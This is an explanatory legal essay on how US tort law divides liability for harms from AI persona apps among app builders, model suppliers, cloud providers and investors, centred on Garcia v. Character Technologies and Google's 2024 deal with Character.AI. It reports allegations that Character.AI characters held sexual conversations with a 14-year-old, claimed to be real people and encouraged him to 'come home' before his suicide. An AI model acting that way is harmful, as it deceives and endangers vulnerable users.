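# Who pays when an AI persona app causes harm: liability among app builders, model suppliers, cloud providers and investors

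## The firms behind a persona app and the rules that divide losses among them

A persona app is a product that mainly offers conversation with a simulated character, such as a companion, a figure from fiction or a talking toy. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. The app builder, the firm that designs the app and offers it to the public, rarely makes every part of it. The character's lines come from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that can support many different products. Often another firm, the model supplier, has trained that model. A cloud provider rents out the computers, and investors cover the costs until the app earns money. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued app builders, and some of the firms behind them, over deaths and injuries that they attribute to conversations with these characters.

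Those suits rest mainly on tort law, the rules that let people who have been harmed claim money from whoever is legally responsible. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges worked out much of it in cases about machines, cars and chemicals. It determines whether a firm is liable and, if several are, how much each must pay. When the app builder is a young company with little money, how the loss is divided can matter to a family almost as much as the verdict.

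*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a firm as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work with AI. The firm that receives those inputs is downstream. The paper draws on more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations and the ties between them. Many of these organisations have several roles. For example, a cloud provider may also train models and distribute apps. The terms "the cloud provider" and "the model supplier" below therefore refer to roles, and one company can fill both.

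### What happens to one message

Suppose a teenager tells a companion character that nothing matters any more. The phone sends the message to the app builder's servers, where the builder can read it alongside the user's stated age and all earlier messages. The builder's software can hold the message back or reply with a crisis line number.

A language model by itself retains nothing between requests, so for each message that goes on to the model, the app builder's software assembles a new bundle containing a description of the character (name, temperament, way of speaking, feelings towards the user), stored notes about the user, the latest stretch of the conversation and finally the new message. On some apps another user has written the character description, but the app builder still decides what a description may contain, how far back the memory reaches and whether the bundle includes an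 instruction about self-harm.

These choices can decide whether anyone notices a danger. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose designer cut the memory between turns. If a user asks about a school shooting and later searches for one school's map and for local gun shops, the combination never sets off an alarm. Hilbert would shift responsibility for that failure from the firm that trained the model to the firm that designed the chat.

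The foundation model then computes a reply, one fragment of a word at a time, from the bundle and its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The model supplier did most of its work months earlier, when it chose the training data and tuned the model's general behaviour. The app builder may have trained the model further on romantic or dramatic dialogue. The cloud provider, whose chips run the computation, can shut down a customer's machines, but it does not ordinarily read the conversation and has no practical way to alter an individual reply.

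A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that scores text for things like sexual content or self-harm. It may check the user's message, the model's reply, or both. The app builder, the model supplier or the cloud provider may run the filter, and whoever runs it can block or replace a reply. Some apps have no filter.

Two other parties, the app store and the investors, don't handle the messages between users and the persona. The app store reviews the app, shows its age rating and can remove it. Investors can use their money and board seats to press for growth or caution, but they can't switch the app off themselves.

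*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, describes how knowledge is split along such a chain. Developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they bring it into the setting where harm occurs. The study concludes that no single actor has the complete picture. That is true of persona apps too, though it may understate how much the app builder knows and controls. The builder cannot see inside the model, but it sees every message and reply and can stop either.

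### Three ways to supply a model

How much the model supplier can see and stop depends on the form of supply.

| | Paid online access | Negotiated licence | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On servers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls | Where the contract allows, often on machines the app builder rents | On any machine the app builder chooses |
| What the supplier can see | Requests and replies, unless it has promised not to look or keep them | Whatever the contract entitles it to see | Nothing |
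| Whether it can change the model later | Yes, for every customer | Through updates, if the contract provides for them | It can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |
| Whether it can stop the app | Yes, by closing the account | By ending the licence, if need be in court | Hardly; at most it can sue over the licence terms |

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its maker. Hilbert proposes that responsibility follow control. If an app builder strips the safeguards from a model it accesses online, some responsibility should shift from the developer to the app builder. Clear warnings on an open model should also shift responsibility downstream. This proposal is not settled law, but it fits the older rules fairly well, because most of them depend on what a firm knew and could have done.

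### When a firm is liable at all

**Negligence** is the usual basis for a claim. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, that this failure caused the harm, and that there was real damage. Each element gets harder to prove the further up the supply chain the defendant is. Negligence is easier to prove against an app builder that ignored repeated messages about suicide than against a cloud provider that never saw them.

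Under **strict product liability**, the seller of a defective product and the other firms in its chain of distribution are liable for injuries the defect causes, even if none of them was careless. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), the California Court of Appeal traced the reasons for this rule through earlier cases: injured people are badly placed to protect themselves, the shop may be the only firm they can practically sue, and businesses that deal with one another can settle among themselves who bears the cost.

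The product must still have a defect in its manufacture, warnings or design, and with software the argument is usually about design. California has two tests for design defects, which the California Court of Appeal set out in *Romine v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (2014). Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, they ask whether the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

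Jaklin Romine's car seat collapsed backwards in a rear-end collision and left her quadriplegic. The court let the jury judge the seat by what ordinary consumers would expect, so the defendants could not defend it with expert testimony about its risks and benefits. A family suing over a persona app would probably want the same test, since most people have a view about what a companion should not tell a suicidal child. The app builder would rather argue about the drawbacks of a stricter filter for its other users.

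Strict liability does not cover services, so in *Romine* it did not apply to the engineering firm that had helped design the seat but neither made nor sold it. A cloud provider that only rents out computing time can make much the same argument. Whether a persona app is a product remains in dispute, although in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed at the pleading stage.

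**The component-part rule** protects suppliers whose sound part ends up in someone else's bad product. The usual statement is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in the 1990s. Courts may adopt it or not. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). A seller of components is liable on either of these grounds:

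- the component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm;
- the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

The facts of *Davis* carry over well to software. Komatsu made metal presses with a light curtain, a beam that stopped the line when a hand crossed it. Another company laid out the factory line to the owner's specifications and placed a robot inside the beam, so the line could run only with the last press's curtain off. A worker reached in and lost most of the fingers on one hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the Tennessee judges confirmed the principle behind that ruling. The light curtain is comparable to a model supplier's safety filter that an app builder has turned off.

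The official comments on section 5 explain that without the rule, a parts maker would have to develop enough expertise to review other firms' designs. They indicate that substantial participation can include designing a component specifically for the finished product at the manufacturer's invitation, helping to change the product's design to accept the component, or playing a large part in choosing it. Building to a buyer's specifications does not count, and technical advice about the component is not enough by itself. By that standard, a supplier that gives ordinary help with an online model does not participate substantially, but one that works jointly on a companion's behaviour may.

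California follows the same rule, according to Justia's text of the standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*. In *Romine*, however, the Court of Appeal limited the rule to generic, off-the-shelf parts and denied its protection to the makers of a seat designed for one model of pickup. The state's highest court had left open whether the rule was limited in this way. A general-purpose model sold to thousands of customers looks like an off-the-shelf part, while a version tuned for one company's characters looks more like the seat.

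Florida law is less settled. When the Florida Bar Journal published *The Buck Stops Here*, the state's supreme court had not expressly adopted section 5, though an appeal court had quoted it. The article favours adoption but acknowledges that the rule could let a parts supplier escape liability when the maker of the finished product is bankrupt. It replies that most product suits carry some such risk, and that a supplier with superior knowledge of the danger would be liable anyway.

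None of this settles whether a foundation model can be "defective in itself". If a model readily produces sexual talk with a user who claims to be a child, that could be seen as a flaw in the component or as a general ability that the app builder failed to restrict. The press cases offer little help because a press doesn't come with a built-in way of talking to people.

**Aiding and abetting** liability applies to firms that helped with someone else's wrong. Under the usual American test, the claimant must show that another party committed a tort, that the defendant knew of it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance or encouragement. Knowledge is normally the hardest of these to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), under a federal anti-terrorism statute, the US Supreme Court declined to treat social media companies as accomplices merely because they knew that a terrorist group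 used services open to everyone. A cloud provider that rents identical machines to any customer can cite that reasoning in its defence. The defence is weaker for a supplier that has read complaints about a particular app and then helps make its characters more engaging.

**Limited liability** means that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts. Courts make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, when an owner has run the company as an extension of itself and treating the two as legally separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Typical evidence is that the owner mixed its bank accounts with the company's or deliberately kept the company without funds. The tests vary by state, and a venture fund with a minority stake and one board seat is far from meeting them. An investor that itself did something wrongful is liable for its own conduct, so the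 claimant does not need to pierce the veil.

### Dividing a 10 million dollar judgment

Suppose a jury awards 10 million dollars and puts 60 percent of the fault on the app builder, 30 percent on the model supplier and 10 percent on the cloud provider. The app builder is largely judgment-proof because it has only 2 million dollars, far less than it owes.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the victim the whole sum. The victim collects the full 10 million by taking 2 million from the app builder and 8 million from the other two, in any proportion. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The model supplier pays 3 million, the cloud provider pays 1 million and the app builder pays the 2 million it has, so the victim collects 6 million and loses the other 4 million.

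A firm that pays more than its share can seek to recover money from the others. Contribution is a claim for the excess, while indemnity shifts the entire loss, either under a contract or because the law regards one party as the real source of the harm. In a California case that *Wimberly* describes, a jury assigned 80 percent of the fault for a shopping-cart injury to Safeway, which had maintained the cart badly, and 20 percent to the manufacturer. Safeway sought contribution to split the loss equally, but the state's supreme court held that the loss should be divided according to comparative fault. Both kinds of claim are limited by what the other firm can pay, so an app builder's promise to indemnify its model supplier is worth nothing once the victim has taken the 2 million.

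The argument for joint and several liability is that when one wrongdoer is insolvent, the loss should fall on a firm that shares the blame rather than on the injured person. California's voters accepted the opposing argument in 1986, when they passed Proposition 51. According to its text, "deep pocket" defendants end up paying all the damages even when they are only slightly at fault, which raises prices and insurance premiums.

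### California and Florida

The California Supreme Court has explained that before 1986, joint and several liability in the state covered all of a victim's losses. Proposition 51 limited it to economic damages, which include medical bills, lost earnings and burial costs. Under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, each defendant owes only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as pain and emotional distress. If 3 million of the 10 million were economic, the victim could collect up to 7.8 million: the full 3 million, 2.8 million from the supplier and the cloud provider for their shares of the rest, and the app builder's 2 million.

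Strict product liability can restore a firm's liability for the full 10 million. In *Wimberly*, a mountain bike's fork broke because of a bad weld. The distributor wanted the jury to assign fault to the Taiwanese firm that had made it, but the Court of Appeal refused. Where one defective product causes the whole injury, the firms in its chain of distribution cannot reduce what they owe the victim, including damages for pain and suffering, by blaming each other.

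*Romine* complicates this. The jury found damages of $24.7 million and put 20 percent of the fault on the seat firms and 80 percent on the speeding driver. The trial judge had not let the jury consider the carmaker or the makers of the seat belt and the reclining mechanism. The Court of Appeal sent the case back for a new division of fault that could include them, because more than one defective product might have contributed. A California model supplier therefore has good reason to argue that its model and the app are separate products, while a family has equally good reason to argue that they are one. Proposition 51 does not protect deliberate wrongdoers. In *Burch v. CertainTeed*, as Justia summarises it, the Court of Appeal held an intentional wrongdoer jointly liable for both economic and non-economic damages.

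Florida went further and in 2006 abolished joint liability for most negligence cases. Under the current statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), courts enter judgment by percentage of fault for both economic and non-economic losses. A claimant who bears more than half of the blame for their own harm recovers nothing, and defendants may well invoke this rule when a user has died by suicide. Defendants can also ask the jury to assign fault to a firm that is not in the case, if they name it in time and prove its fault. HPY Law's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* (2016) notes that this works even when the absent firm is bankrupt, so the rule helps a model supplier whose customer has collapsed.

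The statute does not cover actions based on intentional torts. The Florida Bar Journal's *Joint and Several Liability in Florida* argues that courts probably should not split fault either when a defendant was negligent in letting someone else do foreseeable harm, as when a health plan fails to check the credentials of a doctor who then injures a patient. A supplier that never vetted a reckless app builder could be in the same position, though this extends the article's argument to a new setting.

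It is unsettled whether the percentages apply to strict liability. On its face the statute applies them, because its definition of "negligence action" includes strict liability and products liability. But in 2003 a Florida appeal court, applying an earlier version, held that a manufacturer and a retailer with no fault of its own are jointly liable for all the damages. On 20 May 2026 a federal judge in Fort Lauderdale took a similar view in *Universal Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. Amazon.com Services, LLC* (reproduced by FindLaw). A replacement battery sold on Amazon had allegedly burned a family's home, and Amazon wanted the jury to assign fault to two electric-bike firms further up the supply chain. The judge thought it "unlikely" that he would allow this and said Amazon could bring a claim for indemnity later, but he left the company free to raise the point again at trial.

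Amazon was a seller blaming a firm upstream, while a model supplier would be blaming the app builder downstream. But the judge did not distinguish between the two directions when discussing firms in the same supply chain for the same defective product. If other Florida courts agree, the family in the example would collect 6 million dollars on a negligence verdict and 10 million on a strict liability verdict against all three firms.

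## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a court lets a claim against Google proceed

Megan Garcia sued the company that built the persona app Character.AI, that company's two founders, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, let all but one of Garcia's claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). Her order applied the component-part rule and the law of aiding and abetting to Google, a large company behind the app.

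The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true and decide only whether they plausibly amounted to a legal wrong. She had no evidence to weigh, and no court has established whether Garcia's account of what Google did and knew is true.

### What Garcia alleged

According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Over the following months he became withdrawn, quit a school basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to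 the character he felt he had fallen in love with, and the replies encouraged him to "come home". He died soon afterwards.

Before founding Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and formed their company, which launched its app about a year later.

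In May 2023, Google's cloud business began supplying Character Technologies with the chips that ran its model. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a debt that the holder can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders. Garcia also alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app. She made this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that she believed it but could not yet show it.

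### Google as a supplier of parts

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component. Conway took the component-part rule from *Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing*, a 2002 Florida appeal court decision that relied on the Restatement. Garcia's claim depended on the rule's second ground for liability, substantial participation in integrating a component into the product's design.

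Conway rejected one version of her claim. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. Conway compared this to *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which the same court rejected the argument that drug companies had supplied a "component" to generic manufacturers that copied their labelling. This limit matters a lot in AI because almost every language model builds on published research, much of it from Google.

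But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, which gave her a component on which to base the claim. Conway looked to the cloud contract for Google's role in integrating that component. Garcia alleged that the company needed Google's infrastructure to build and maintain its products, and that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". In Conway's view, this "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Under this theory, the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

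Conway contrasted these allegations with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a case in the same court about a seat maker that had designed its car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court found that this collaboration alone did not amount to substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car, since most components are meant to work inside some finished product. Conway cited the case in one line without explaining the difference, which is presumably that the seat maker had worked only on its own part, while Google allegedly kept the whole product running.

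Conway treated the model and the contributed technology as the component, and used Google's chips only to show that Google had helped to integrate it. Under that reasoning, a company that only rented out chips would have no component to integrate. Garcia did not claim that the chips were faulty, and they would have run a safer version of the app just as well. Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, talked as if chips and hosting were a component too. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), he called it historic that Google could be liable as a parts manufacturer "for supplying the digital infrastructure that powered Character.AI".

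The hardware is weak evidence even of integration, because the rule concerns integration into the product's *design*. Renting out chips does not determine how a character talks, how much it remembers or what happens when a user mentions suicide. The chips were necessary, but so was the electricity, so their necessity adds little. The seat maker in *Bearint* arguably did more design work with its customer than Google did by renting out computers, which makes Conway's contrast hard to defend. Garcia's stronger allegation was that Google had contributed technology to the design itself. If internal documents had revealed Google engineers adapting a Google model for Character.AI, she would have shown integration in the ordinary sense.

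Google denied all of this, and its spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. That may be true, but a court does not consider a defendant's denial when it rules on a motion to dismiss. To decide the point, the court would have needed evidence about whose code and whose trained model the app had started from, and the companies held most of it.

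In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman read the order as suggesting that any firm that lets others build on its language model could be strictly liable for whatever harm results. He warned that model makers would then stop supplying outside developers and offer only their own products, in a market he already considers an oligopoly.

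Conway did not go that far. She rejected the claim based on published technology, and Garcia still had to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the death. Goldman's worry is more realistic for paid online access, where the app cannot operate without the supplier. If supplying necessary hardware is enough to show integration, every such supplier meets that part of the test. A firm that publishes open weights and hosts nothing is better placed, although it has still supplied a working part, which the drug companies in *Levine* had not.

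### Google as an accomplice

Under the precedents that Conway applied, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew of the wrong, not if it was careless or even reckless in failing to notice it. Many of these precedents are about banks with fraudulent customers. A bank is not liable merely because it disregarded red flags such as unusual transactions. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo* (2014), however, a claim survived because the bank's own fraud investigator had allegedly examined the customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

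Conway thought Google's position resembled that of the bank in *Perlman*. Garcia alleged that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects, that several Google employees had researched the dangers its models posed to users, and that Character Technologies had built its app on LaMDA. Conway held that, if these allegations were true, it was plausible to infer that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

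This inference assumes that Character.AI's model still had the trait that worried Google's researchers, and that Google knew it did. The Wells Fargo investigator had looked at the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had looked at Google's models, and the warning that Garcia quoted dates from 2021, before Character Technologies had released anything. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not consider any fixes Google or Character Technologies had made after 2021, and that evidence of such fixes might have changed the result at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence before trial.

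The inference has some basis, though. The researchers worried that people take fluent text for the words of someone who means them, and a company that sells lifelike characters has little reason to remove that effect. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's characters stuttered and said "uhm", and that many of them insisted they were real people. Google also knew more about what its customer was making than most cloud providers do, because it had refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds and knew the two men who then left to build a similar product.

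A bigger problem for Garcia may be that the warning was so general. Its wording came from a public conference paper by the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. If knowing that people over-trust chatbots counts as knowing that a particular chatbot is defective, practically every model supplier has that knowledge. A supplier that studies its models' dangers and records the results would also be creating evidence against itself, which a competitor could avoid by not doing the research. Complaints or test results about Character.AI itself, sent to Google while Google was supplying the chips, would have been much better proof that it knew of a defect.

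Google also argued that aiding and abetting liability cannot apply to strict product liability claims, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing of any defect. Conway disagreed, reasoning that a helper can know the manufacturer is distributing a defective product, even if the manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant to its liability.

Garcia also had to show that Google gave Character Technologies substantial assistance. Courts consider the nature of the wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present when the wrong occurred, its relationship to the wrongdoer and its state of mind. Citing *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Conway accepted that generic, routine business services do not count. But Twitter had offered everyone the same service, whereas Google's cloud services, she wrote, "were only available to highly sophisticated parties"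 and had been "catered to fit" Character Technologies' specific needs. She also mentioned the amount and duration of Google's help and the companies' close relationship.

The technology trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) attacked this distinction in a brief supporting Google. They argued that "catered" seemed to mean only that Character Technologies had picked and configured tools from Google's public catalogue, as any business customer does. They quoted Google's argument that Garcia had alleged only "a general service, available to numerous other business customers". They warned that if that is enough, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses are exposed too, as are companies like Cloudflare, which speeds up websites, and Stripe, which processes payments. None of these firms can review at scale how customers use their services.

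They were right about the word "catered", because Conway never said what Google had tailored, and almost any customer that rents AI chips in bulk is highly sophisticated. A workable line between routine and customised services would depend on whether the customisation was related to the harm. Helping to tune how a character responds to a lonely teenager is related to it, unlike reserving enough chips for a customer's evening traffic.

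The warning about Stripe and Cloudflare is less convincing. A claimant would have to show that the provider actually knew of the customer's wrongdoing. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also did not discuss the LaMDA research. A payment processor does not normally build an early version of its customer's product and then decline to release it because of safety concerns.

### Claims against all the defendants together

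Google objected that five of the eight claims against it treated the defendants as a single company. Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought each defendant could tell from it what they had to answer.

When she turned to negligence, Conway grouped the defendants herself. Under Florida law, a firm owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. Conway found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and that they could control it. That makes sense for Character Technologies, but Google did not release the app, and Conway did not ask what a cloud provider and creditor could have done about the way its characters behaved. Google could perhaps have cut off the computers, or threatened to. In any later negligence claim against a supplier, courts will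 have to decide whether that counts as control over the risk.

Conway was stricter about unjust enrichment, a claim that makes a defendant hand back a benefit it would be unfair to keep. Google's access to models trained on users' conversations was not enough, because that benefit was indirect. But Garcia also alleged that Google had access to user data, including Sewell's. Conway held that this might count as a direct benefit, though she added that the evidence might show the allegation to be false.

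The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia responded with a version of piercing the corporate veil, arguing that they had controlled the company so completely that the court's power over it extended to them. She alleged that they had formed the company to get around Google's safety procedures. Conway thought the complaint could "conceivably" support this theory, gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders raise the objection again after 90 days. Conway did not find them personally liable for the company's debts.

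### Product, speech and Section 230

The component claim depended on Character.AI being a product. The defendants argued that it was a service, which would rule out strict liability for both Google and the app builder. Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. Conway listed some of the design choices that Garcia criticised: the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content and the characters' human mannerisms.

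The app builder makes most of these choices. Only the mannerisms can be traced to the model, and they are hard to separate from the words in which they appear. The ruling is therefore more useful to a family suing an app builder than to one suing a model supplier, which can argue that it contributed only expression. Goldman considers the distinction "illusory" in every case, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would limit product liability to physical goods. But some defects do seem separable, since a jury could decide whether an app for teenagers needed age checks without reading any messages.

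The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, so winning this point would have freed Google too. They relied on users' right to receive speech, and Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert that right on its users' behalf. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

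Goldman called the ruling on speech plainly wrong, since speech consists of stringing words together, and noted that Barrett's separate opinion is not law. Conway only declined to end the case on that ground before seeing any evidence. She did not rule that chatbot output is never speech, so his objection is not decisive. Defendants still raise the free speech defence. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow who brought the suit has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

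Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually gives internet companies another defence, because it protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. As Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out, Conway did not address Section 230, so her order does not help or hurt a supplier that raises it in another case. An app builder would probably struggle with this defence because its own software composed the messages, while a cloud provider has a better argument that they were another firm's content.

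### The attempt at an early appeal

A defendant in federal court normally cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The judge may allow it if the appeal concerns a controlling and debatable question of law and could significantly speed up the case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported an appeal. Character Technologies wanted a higher court to rule on speech, while Google wanted a ruling on aiding and abetting. Google and technology groups warned that the order created uncertainty for every company that serves other businesses and could "upend activities long understood to be lawful", as Miller (2025) reported in *Google hopes to escape US Character.AI suit as chatbot risks ensnare suppliers*.

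Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be important but that answering them would do little to advance a negligence and wrongful death case (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025). Conway also denied four requests to file outside briefs, which she considered unhelpful (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025).

On 15 July 2025 the judge refused permission to appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports two reasons: the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and the appeal court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations. The second reason also partly answers the trade associations, which had asked whether a company can be liable for providing *standard* cloud services. In this case the parties disagreed about whether the services were standard.

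The order therefore remained the ruling of one trial judge, which other courts are free to follow or ignore. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two defence lawyers, thought it had shifted the fight over AI harms into product liability. In *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, they cited new complaints against Google and OpenAI as evidence that the idea was spreading, as well as the California courts' decision to group a set of suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". But a complaint gives only one side's argument, and grouping cases is an administrative step.

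According to the National Law Review, the California cases have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in them as a "software based service". Those cases also will not show whether Conway was right about Google, because OpenAI built both the model and the app, so there is no separate supplier.

### The settlement of January 2026

Garcia's case ended before any judge or jury decided whether Google had supplied part of Character.AI or had known it was dangerous. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached a settlement with Character Technologies, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement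 or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In mid-February, Calvert still wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that the settlements "may soon arrive".

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the settlement terms, which judges still had to approve. Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI and the families' law firm later issued a joint statement about youth safety, but Google did not join it or answer Duffy's request for comment.

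The public therefore doesn't know whether Google paid anything or how the defendants divided the cost. That division would be worth knowing because Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Google can still deny in any other case that it supplied a component or knew of a defect, and a new claimant would have to prove both.

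## Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI: licensing the model and hiring the founders

On 2 August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's language model and rehired the company's two founders, reportedly for $2.7 billion. The deal came five months after Sewell Setzer's death and less than three months before his mother sued. Google did not buy the company, which kept the app, its users and its debts. This is called a licence-and-hire deal, or an acqui-hire.

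Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the two winning bids for its assets totaled just over $52 million, about 2 percent of the 2024 price. Anyone with a claim the company can't pay therefore has a reason to pursue the money from 2024, or the people and firms that paid and received it.

### From LaMDA to the licence

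Garcia's complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas began working on their startup while Google still employed them, and that Google encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology behind LaMDA. They left in 2021, and in 2023 Google became the startup's cloud provider and took the convertible note.

Character.AI had raised $193 million from investors including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in late 2023 it was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars from Google, Reuters reported. By the summer of 2024 it had millions of users, but its subscription revenue fell far short of its costs. Talks about a large funding round had stalled for months, according to *Google takes another startup out of the AI race*, a newsletter column from the time of the deal.

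Google's lawyers in Delaware, Potter Anderson, confirm that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology and that both founders returned to Google with some of the research team. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. The defendants told Judge Conway in April 2025 that only Google had such a licence. By the newsletter's count, about 30 people moved to Google and about 140 stayed at Character.AI. Garcia also alleged that Google withdrew its convertible note and that the founders left behind "a shell of a company".

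Character.AI kept operating after the 2024 deal, so calling it a "shell" at that point was an exaggeration. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* noted that the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive and most of the team went on developing the app. But the company had lost the people who knew its model best. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), it said it would make "greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own". According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*, its leaders told staff that open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 would replace the in-house ones. A legal claim about a conversation in 2025 may therefore involve a different model supplier from a claim about one in 2023.

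### Who received the money

Most of the money seems to have gone to shareholders. Investors were to be paid at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). That was about $88 a share, or 2.5 times what investors had paid in 2023. Employees received cash for the shares they had earned and were to receive more as they earned the rest. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

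Accounts differ on how the money reached Character.AI's investors. According to the newsletter, Google was paying them, although technically no shares were changing hands. According to Olive's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a brief summary of a Financial Times report, Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership among its employees. Both accounts could be true if Google paid Character.AI, which then paid its shareholders. Neither firm has published a breakdown, so the public does not know how much stayed in the business to pay for moderators, safety work or damages.

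### Why the debts stayed with the company

A firm can usually acquire another firm's business in one of three ways. In a merger, the combined company takes on all the debts by law. If the buyer purchases the shares, the target still owes its debts, but the buyer now owns the target. If the buyer purchases only assets, such as a factory or a brand, the debts normally stay with the seller, because the seller is supposed to have received a fair price from which it can pay them.

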